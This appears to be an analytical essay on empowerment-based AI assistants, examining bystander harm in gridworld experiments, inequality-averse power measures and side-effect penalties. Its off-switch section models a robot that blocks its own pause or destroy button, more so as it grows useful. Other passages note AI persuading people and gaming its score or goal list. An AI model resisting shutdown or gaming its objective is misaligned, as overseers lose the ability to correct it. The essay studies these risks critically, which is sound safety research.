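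These grids were designed to contain a bottleneck, a narrow passage that only one person or assistant can use at a time. The figure of 106 out of 110 therefore shows that the harm occurs reliably in spaces with a bottleneck, but not that it is common elsewhere.

### What happened on randomly generated grids

A second test used 400 generated 5 × 5 grids, with empowerment measured three steps ahead. It compared assistants that maximize the user's empowerment with assistants that infer the user's goal, at four levels of assistant capability.

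With the weakest assistants, maximizing empowerment disempowered the bystander in 43% of grids, and goal inference did so in 49%. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the rates were 27% for empowerment and 96% for goal inference. Rates at the two levels of assistant ability in between were also between 27% and 96%.

The gap of six percentage points between the weakest assistants could be chance, but the gap of 69 points surely isn't. This comparison is some of the best evidence for milder failure, because both kinds of assistant left out the same person in the same sort of world. Goal inference also did much more harm when the assistant could freeze people, while empowerment did less. If that pattern held more widely, empowerment would have the advantage in the cases that matter most.

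The result also changes the paper's lesson. An assistant that knows what its user wants can be far worse for everyone else than a goal-agnostic one, presumably because it can pursue that aim more single-mindedly. The first version's warning that goal-agnostic objectives can become misaligned once several people are involved still holds, since even the lowest rate means harm to the bystander in more than a quarter of grids.

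Maximizing the user's empowerment wasn't always safer for the bystander than inferring the user's goal. In one grid, the assistant that maximized empowerment stayed on the bystander's goal, and the assistant that inferred goals did not. The empowerment objective doesn't penalize standing there unless it restricts the user. Goal inference sometimes protects a bystander by accident. If the user and the bystander are heading for the same square, an assistant that knows where the user is going will keep that square clear for both.

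The percentages give the share of grids in which the bystander lost influence, not how much influence they lost. An assistant that slightly narrows the bystander's options in half of all grids has a higher rate than one that traps them completely in a quarter of them. The claim of milder failure is mainly about how bad the harm gets, so the comparison doesn't directly test it.

### A mistake that may have protected the bystander

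Yang and colleagues suspect that empowerment did better because the assistant was wrong about the bystander. The bystander was heading for a goal, but the assistant assumed that it moved at random when estimating the user's empowerment.

For example, suppose the user needs to go through a doorway, and a bystander two squares away is walking towards it. An assistant that predicts the bystander's movement correctly expects them to be in the doorway in two steps, so it can help the user by freezing the bystander. But if the assistant thinks the bystander picks at random from five actions at each step, it expects only a 1 in 25 chance that they will be there in two steps, so freezing them seems to help the user very little.

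If this explanation is right, the mild outcome was partly luck. Correcting the assistant's model of the bystander would improve its estimate of the user's empowerment, but could also make the assistant treat the bystander worse. The fourth step of the argument treats measurement errors as a cause of less useful help, but here an error may have limited the harm.

A direct test would give the empowerment assistant an accurate model of the bystander and check whether the rate rises from 27% towards 96%. If it stayed low, the case for empowerment would be considerably stronger. The random model clearly doesn't prevent harm to bystanders everywhere, since the assistant in the hand-designed grid still learned to freeze one.

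Unlike a user, a bystander may also have no way to reject the help or switch the assistant off when something goes wrong, and may not know that the assistant caused the problem. The simulated bystanders couldn't complain or put the box back, so the tests may overstate how long the harm would last among real people who can talk to each other. But the tests are fairly realistic for someone who has no say over the assistant.

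### Counting the bystander too

An obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Joint empowerment does this by adding the two people's scores:

$$\mathcal{E}^{U+B}(s) = I(A^U; S^U \mid s) + I(A^B; S^B \mid s)$$

The first term is the information that the user's actions carry about the user's later state, and the second is the same quantity for the bystander. In this version, the assistant calculates both as if the user and bystander acted at random.

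The idea came from research on programs that cooperate on a shared task. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) added empowerment to the usual task reward. The paper notes that empowerment encourages agents to react to one another whether or not their reactions are good, and it relies on the task reward to select the good ones. A goal-agnostic assistant has no task reward to make that selection.

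Yang and colleagues expected joint empowerment to fail but found that it worked quite well. They tried it on the 106 versions of the first grid in which the original objective had disempowered the bystander. According to their main text, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these and didn't change significantly in the other 48%. (Their appendix has these the other way round, with 51 grids in which it rose and 55 in which it didn't.)

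The improvement mostly undoes the harm. In grids where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended up about 2% higher than with a random assistant. In the other grids, it was about 0.6% lower, which could be due to chance.

When the assistant counted the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's, the user earned significantly less reward across the 106 grids than with an assistant that counted only the user's, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the original version of the grid, though, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

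An earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), was more optimistic. It described extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The later results suggest that this is possible but makes the assistant less helpful to the person it serves. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what the assistant is for. A family might accept a slower care robot if it stopped trapping people in hallways, but someone who depends on the robot to get out of bed might not.

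Designers could change how much harm falls on bystanders by giving people different weights. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposed that a learning agent should consider how its actions affect other people's future welfare and ability to act, and showed how it could treat particular individuals or groups differently. Where the harm is pointless, as with the box in the hallway, a tiny weight on the bystander is enough in principle, because moving aside helps the user just as much. Larger weights matter only when the two people's interests conflict, and then someone has to decide whose options count for more.

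### Giving more weight to people with less power

A plain sum has another weakness, which is that a large gain for one person can outweigh the loss of everything another person has. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that makes this harder:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

I_h is the power of person h in bits, based on the goals that person can attain, and ξ sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. They derive this form from requirements such as that swapping two people's power must not change the total, and that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must count as an improvement. Adding someone with unlimited power must also leave the total unchanged, so very powerful people barely affect it.

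When ξ is 1 and people can attain their goals with certainty, each person adds 1/n to the sum inside the logarithm, where n is the number of goals that person can attain. The total P is higher when this sum is smaller.

Suppose an assistant can either push a box in front of a bystander's door or leave the door clear. Blocking the door gives the user eight options and leaves the bystander one. Leaving it clear gives the user three and the bystander two. The table shows how each objective scores the two choices.

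| Assistant's choice | User's power alone | Plain sum | Heitzig and Potham's total, ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits | −0.17 bits |
| Leave the door clear | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 0.26 bits |

An assistant that adds up the bits would still shut the bystander in, while one that uses the inequality-averse total would leave the door clear. No number of extra options for the user would change the second assistant's decision, because shutting the bystander in leaves them a single option, which adds 1 to the sum, and the sum for leaving the door clear is only 0.83.

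Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in their 2025 paper for roughly this reason. With that value, the assistant can't make up for taking away a person's last choice between two options by giving more power to any one other person who already has at least two options. The protection is much weaker for people with plenty of options. If two people have 20 options each, the assistant can take one from the first as long as it gives the second at least two more. If the second person has 40, it must give them at least five more.

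The protection also weakens as more people benefit. If three users would each go from three options to eight, the sum is 1.375 for pushing the box and 1.5 for leaving the door clear, so the assistant chooses the lower sum and pushes the box. Heitzig and Potham prove that a person's last choice is safe from any gains by k others, who start with two options each, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against 1,000 others therefore requires a ξ of about 10. At that value, the total depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power, and the assistant would turn down large benefits for many people to avoid a small loss for that person.

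This objective wouldn't prevent everything that Yang and colleagues count as disempowerment. In their first grid, the bystander starts out better off than the trapped user. The inequality-averse total would favour cutting the bystander from eight options to four if that were the only way to raise the user from one to two. That seems fair, but it means an assistant could take a lot from a bystander who never agreed to share.

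The calculation also requires much more information than measuring the user's influence alone. The assistant needs a list of everyone who counts, a set of possible goals for each person, and a model of how each person would act on each goal. Joint empowerment requires less information, but the assistant still has to know what every bystander can do. Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic with many bystanders. A visitor who isn't on the list has no more protection than a bystander has when the assistant measures only the user's influence.

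Errors in the lists of goals can also remove the protection. Heitzig and Potham warn that dividing some goals into many more variations than others distorts the measure. Suppose the list describes each of the bystander's two options as four slightly different goals, which the bystander always attains together. The bystander seems to have eight goals with the door clear and four with it blocked. The sum is now 0.375 for pushing the box, lower than the 0.458 for leaving the door clear, so the assistant shuts the bystander in because it overestimates how much power they have left. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also mention that an assistant with an objective based on attaining goals can game the choice of its own list.

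No experiment has yet shown whether the inequality-averse total would keep a hallway clear. The only simulation in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper has one person, so it can't show how power would be shared among several people, and their 2026 paper is purely theoretical. The follow-up by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also considers a robot with a single human.

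## Whether mild failure is enough for advanced systems

The sixth step of the argument holds that milder worst cases are reason enough to prefer empowerment. Even if its worst cases were milder, empowerment would only be the better of two designs. Both might still be too dangerous for a highly capable system, and designers have other options, including not building the system.

### What would count as enough

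Mild failure would be enough only if losses stayed limited as the system became more capable, and if people could notice and undo them. The losses would also have to stay small when added up across all users.

A robot that opens the wrong door meets all these conditions, while an AI system that runs a power grid may meet none of them. The conditions also depend on one another, because people can undo a loss only if they notice it and still have enough influence to act. If 100 million people use an assistant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious, permanent loss, about 10,000 people will suffer one each year, even though almost every user would call the assistant safe.

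### Why empowerment might get safer with capability

Some supporters of empowerment argue that its failures should become milder as AI improves. Nearly every long-term goal requires knowledge, money, health and survival. One person may want to found a school and another to sail round the world, but for the next ten years both should save money and look after themselves. An AI that knows neither goal can help with both, and the further ahead it plans, the more the best plans for different goals overlap. But a learned model of someone's values becomes less accurate as those values change.

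Heitzig and Potham argue more cautiously that safe behaviour follows from a single objective instead of separate rules. They expect a robot with their objective to ask for confirmation, make commitments, share resources fairly and get out of people's way.

The argument about shared plans works during the ten years when both people are saving, but not on the day when one wants to buy the school building and the other wants to buy the boat. Critics also point to people who deliberately give up options for a while, such as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who let themselves be tied to a tree. Supporters answer that the tourists are exchanging money for knowledge and a good story, which is another kind of influence. That answer seems right for the tourists but less convincing for the protesters.

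The two sides disagree most sharply about someone who wants to die. Supporters think any well-designed AI would prevent suicide, because most people in that state would choose relief from their suffering if they could have it. They therefore count this case in favour of empowerment. Critics worry more about ordinary decisions. They argue that people have lost control of an AI if they must overpower it or bargain with it whenever they want something that lowers their empowerment score.

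Critics also worry that an AI could persuade people to want power for its own sake, since someone who never uses their influence keeps the AI's score high. Supporters concede that the AI would probably try to influence people, but expect the changes to benefit those people in the long run. The measure Heitzig and Potham propose doesn't refer to people's actual goals, so it gives the AI no direct reason to change those goals and no reason to preserve them.

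Supporters also concede that an AI seeking power for itself would at first behave similarly to one seeking it for people, because both would gather knowledge and resources. People who had built the wrong one might not find out from its behaviour until it was too late to stop it.

### Influence that nobody can use

In one of the critics' examples, a machine scrambles a person's choices. The person has 20 switches, and each of the 2²⁰ settings (about a million) leads to a different future. The machine encrypts the setting before acting on it, so the person doesn't know which setting leads to which future. Their empowerment is 20 bits, because their actions completely determine the outcome, but their chance of getting a particular future they want is about one in a million.

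An assistant that maximized empowerment in the original sense would prefer this machine to four clearly labelled doors, which provide only 2 bits of empowerment. It would have measured everything correctly, and a more capable assistant could build a machine with more switches.

Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this because it depends on whether the person would achieve each goal if they pursued it. With their suggested ζ of 2, a person who attains each of 2²⁰ goals with probability 1/2²⁰ has a power of −20 bits, far below the 2 bits for the doors.

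However, this protection relies entirely on the robot's model of the person. If the robot wrongly believed that the person could break the encryption, the same machine would score +20 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn about this kind of "wishful thinking". They say the approach most needs thorough red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately look for ways to make it fail. The tests would have to cover how designers train the model of the world, how detailed it is, and which goals they put on the list.

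### Confirmations and commitments

Asking for confirmation protects people against their own mistakes. In the model discussed earlier, the robot asks once if the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, although Heitzig and Potham (2025) reported that it asks twice. The number of questions rises with the error rate and then falls. With the same 1% discount per step, the robot asks twice at an error rate of 40%, once at 48%, and not at all at 50%, because the answers are then no better than coin tosses and more questions only cause delay.

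The person confirms only that they meant to give the order. If the robot has misjudged the order's consequences, the confirmation doesn't reveal the mistake unless the robot also explains what it expects to happen.

Commitments can increase a person's power directly. Suppose a robot would open whichever of two doors a person walked towards, but the person fears that it might lock them in. They stay where they are whatever their goal is, so their power is 0 bits. If the robot commits to opening the doors, the person can stay or enter either room, which gives them log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

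Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this for a fully rational person and a robot that strictly maximizes its score. The robot does at least as well by committing to whatever it would have done anyway. They acknowledge that a robot usually can't explain a complicated plan in full, and suggest it could instead offer a few labelled buttons, each tied to one way of behaving.

Commitments make a robot more predictable, so people are more likely to notice a problem in advance. But a commitment doesn't make the plan itself safer, and a binding commitment based on a wrong model is harder to undo than a decision the robot can still revise.

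### A robot that blocks its own off switch

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Heitzig and Potham list corrigibility among the behaviours they hope for, but their analysis shows that the robot would usually disable a button that destroys it and sometimes disable a pause button.

In their model, a person has y bits of power from everything else in their life while the robot is active, and x bits while it is paused or destroyed. A working pause button adds 1 bit because it lets the person choose whether the robot runs, and a working destroy button adds another, so the robot has a reason to leave both working. But it also expects the person to use them and so lose its help, temporarily if they pause it and permanently if they destroy it.

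For y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to pause it less than about one time in eleven. Their calculation doesn't match their own objective, though. It effectively scores a situation as −1/y, while the objective defined earlier in the paper scores it as −2^(−y) when y is in bits and the inequality and risk parameters are 1. With that objective, the robot leaves the pause button working only if

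$$\gamma\, p\,(2^{\,y-x} - 1) < 1$$

where p is the probability that the person has the robot paused at any given step. The next table shows what follows for γ = 0.99. The last column assumes that the person never uses the pause button.

| What the robot's help is worth | It allows pausing if the person pauses it | It allows destruction if the chance per step is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any share of the time | 1 in 590 |
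| 3 bits | Less than 14% of the time | 1 in 3,000 |
| 5 bits | Less than 3.3% of the time | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 bits | Less than 0.1% of the time | 1 in 405,000 |

So in the example with 100 and 90 bits, the robot would tolerate being paused about one time in a thousand, not one in eleven. More importantly, the robot becomes less willing to be switched off as it becomes more useful, which is the opposite of what the first condition for sufficiency requires.

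The robot makes no estimation error here, because the person does have less influence without it. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such refusals are undesirable, because they happen only when they increase human power as the objective measures it. That reply is fair if the measure is correct, but people need an off switch mainly in case the measure is wrong, and the robot uses that same measure to decide whether they can have one.

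The model also leaves out the main benefit of the buttons. In it, the person presses them with a fixed probability whatever the robot is doing, so the robot never considers that someone might press one because it is causing harm. The buttons would be more valuable in a realistic model, but only to a robot that takes seriously the possibility that it has gone wrong.

Dependence could make the problem worse, because the robot's help is worth more when people lose the ability to manage without it, which gives the robot more reason to block the pause button. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might break down or become corrupted. Suppose one way of helping gives a person 5 bits while the robot works and 1 bit when it doesn't, and another gives 4.5 and 4 bits. A robot that never expects to break down chooses the first. With the parameters set to 1, a robot chooses the second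 if it expects to be out of action more than about 3% of the time.

This seems a sensible precaution, and a robot that also expected to become corrupted might have a reason to keep its destroy button. But designers would have to pick the probabilities, and a very capable robot might find strong evidence that they were too high. Designers could also build a switch that the robot can't reach, but the robot's objective would still give it a reason to look for a way around the switch, such as persuading people not to use it.

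### How much does soft maximization help?

Heitzig and Potham use soft maximization to limit the damage from actions that only seem empowering. If the robot rates one action 1 bit higher than another, it is 2^(β_r) times as likely to take the higher-rated action, where β_r is the strength of the maximization. Suppose two actions are equally good, but the robot overrates one by 1 bit. It takes the overrated action 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, of the time at strength 1, and 32/(32 + 1), or 97%, of the time at strength 5, almost as often as a strict maximizer would.

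The drawback of a low strength is that the robot also takes actions that it correctly considers bad. The table compares the two strengths. In its last two columns, the robot chooses between one good action and others that it correctly rates 5 bits lower.

| Strength | Takes an action overrated by 1 bit | Takes the only bad action | Takes one of 1,000 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 3% | 97% |
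| 5 | 97% | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 34,000 |

A capable system has a huge number of possible actions, most of them bad, so at strength 1 it would be nearly useless and probably dangerous. Its designers would have to raise the strength to make it competent, which would remove most of the protection against overrated actions.

Soft maximization also gives little protection against large errors. If the robot overrates an action by 10 bits, it takes that action 99.9% of the time even at strength 1. A system that searches through more plans is likely to find larger overestimates, for the reasons given in the discussion of averages and worst cases.

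It also doesn't help much with permanent losses when the robot makes the same choice many times. If an irreversible action that the robot overrates by 1 bit is available at ten decisions, the robot has only a (1/3)¹⁰ chance, or about 1 in 59,000, of avoiding it every time, even at strength 1.

### Tests in larger environments

Most experiments on empowerment use small grids, which reveal little about capable systems. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents in much larger worlds, but the agents maximized their own empowerment and had nobody to assist. One part of each agent learned a set of skills, or ways of behaving, and estimated a state's empowerment from how many distinguishable skills the agent could carry out from there. Another part learned to move to states with high estimates.

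The method was tested in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight enemies. After a billion steps, the agents typically unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external rewards. The agents collected resources and avoided or killed zombies. Early in training, some also built a shelter when enemies appeared.

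These results support the claim that empowerment leads to generally useful behaviour in worlds more complicated than a grid. That behaviour included surviving and acquiring resources, which nobody had told the agents to do. An assistant that maximized a person's empowerment might seek these things for the person, but with Heitzig and Potham's objective, some of the power could end up with the robot. They give the example of a robot whose research findings only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem when people also gain power, but it would make the robot's mistakes harder for people to find and correct.

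Ji and colleagues also had to choose which variables counted. In Crafter they counted only what the agent was carrying. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have raised its score by learning to make itself less healthy on demand. In another environment, a four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. The robot walked to the middle and could ignore the ball when all 42 variables counted, but when only the ball's position counted, it went to the ball and kicked it in different directions.

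In one version, the agents scored highly in the arena through tiny movements that achieved nothing, so the researchers also tracked measures such as the distance to the ball. They could do this because they knew what good behaviour looked like in each world. Designers of an assistant for someone whose goals are unknown to them would have much less to check the score against.

The agents also needed a separate policy to use the influence they had built up. In an environment with a robot gripper and blocks, the policy that maximized empowerment moved next to the blocks and stayed there, and the other policy then knocked them around. This resembles the copilot that hovered instead of landing. An assistant can leave the use of that influence to the person, but only if it lets them act even when doing so lowers the score.

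### Losing control without noticing

Research on real conversations gives some idea of how small failures could add up unnoticed. *Who's in Charge?* used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

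In 0.076% of conversations, the assistant's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming that a conspiracy was following them. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 conversations. The study found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. These two figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

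Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, so their ratings would not have warned the developers. Among conversations that users gave feedback on, such cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, but it could be a change in which users gave feedback. *Who's in Charge?* also argues that the effects can compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that suit them less and less.

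The developers hadn't trained these assistants to maximize empowerment, so the study doesn't show whether assistants trained that way would fail in the same way or do better.

An empowerment measure would detect some of these problems. Some users asked the assistant to write all their romantic messages and sent them word for word. If a person always sends the suggested text, their action is predictable, so their effective empowerment falls. But someone who acts on a false belief can influence the future just as much as someone who is well informed, and effective empowerment doesn't distinguish between them. Heitzig and Potham's measure could, if the robot's own beliefs were accurate, because the robot would predict that the misinformed person is less likely to attain their goals.

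The potential for this kind of harm also varies by subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tested its assistants on programming, where this kind of harm is rare and people can delete a bad suggestion, so its good results may not carry over to advice about a marriage. The paper also recommends empowerment because it leads to actions that help the most people. If the same people are left out every time, their losses add up even when most users gain.

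### Uncertainty, penalties and hybrids

A robot that infers rewards and is unsure what a person wants has a reason to leave its off switch alone, at least until a wrong model of the person makes it confident. A goal-agnostic robot doesn't learn from an attempt to switch it off, and it has more reason to resist as its help becomes more valuable. Uncertain reward inference therefore looks safer with respect to off switches for a very useful robot with a reasonable list of possible rewards, but neither approach looks safe if the robot's model of humans is badly wrong.

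Another alternative is to keep the inferred reward but penalize side effects. The robot scores an action as

$$R(a) - \lambda\, D(a)$$

where R is the inferred reward, D is how much the action puts out of reach compared with doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a robot can warm a house quickly by burning the furniture, which has a reward of 10 and destroys four useful things, or more slowly with the heating, which has a reward of 6 and destroys nothing. It uses the heating if λ is greater than 1. If an error makes burning the furniture seem worth 50, λ has to be greater than 11. A penalty therefore limits the damage only from errors up to the size that its designers planned for.

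Comparing the robot's actions with doing nothing makes these penalties less dangerous around an off switch. The robot incurs no penalty for leaving the switch alone but does incur one for disabling it, as long as the penalty counts what people can do. But it also incurs no penalty for leaving someone locked in a room, so its reason to help has to come from the inferred reward. Heitzig and Potham point out that two well-known versions, attainable utility preservation and relative reachability, measure what the agent itself can still do or reach. Under these versions, an agent could keep its own options open while people lost theirs.

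They also suggest using human power as a limit instead of a target. The robot would infer what its current user wants and help with that, but only through actions that aren't expected to reduce people's long-term power. When the parameters are 1, the score for each step is −2^(−power), so large losses count heavily. Suppose a person has 3 bits of power, and an action would permanently give them 4 bits if it goes well and 0 if it goes badly. The rule allows the action if the chance of the bad outcome is below about 6.7%.

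That is a lot of risk for a permanent loss, though designers could choose stricter parameters. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a limit could also leave the robot with nothing it is allowed to do. For example, leaving the pause button alone breaks the rule because the person may pause the robot and lose its help, but disabling the button also breaks it by taking away an option.

Their other proposal moves between the two designs. The robot starts with equal weight on every possible goal and updates the weights as it watches the person, and designers choose how fast it learns and forgets. Forgetting can help the robot correct a wrong belief sooner. Take the person who walks two steps towards the study to put down an umbrella and then turns back to the kitchen. With β = 5, a robot that never forgets still gives the study a probability of 99.3% after the person's first step back, and doesn't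 favour the kitchen until the third. If the robot instead replaces 10% of its belief with an even split after every step, it never ends a step more than 95% sure of either room, and it gives the kitchen a probability of about 85% after the first step back.

Forgetting doesn't help if the true goal isn't on the list. In that case, switching to empowerment seems more promising, as it might have been on Du and colleagues' grid. But the robot still wouldn't notice its mistake if a wrong goal fit the person's behavior well, as in the roadworks example.

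A hybrid could also be more willing to let people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham's list of possible goals already includes pausing the robot. If the robot learned from people's behaviour, it would give that goal more weight when someone reached for the pause button or asked it to stop, and blocking them would then lower the score. They describe the hybrid only in outline, so nobody yet knows whether this effect would outweigh the value of the robot's help.
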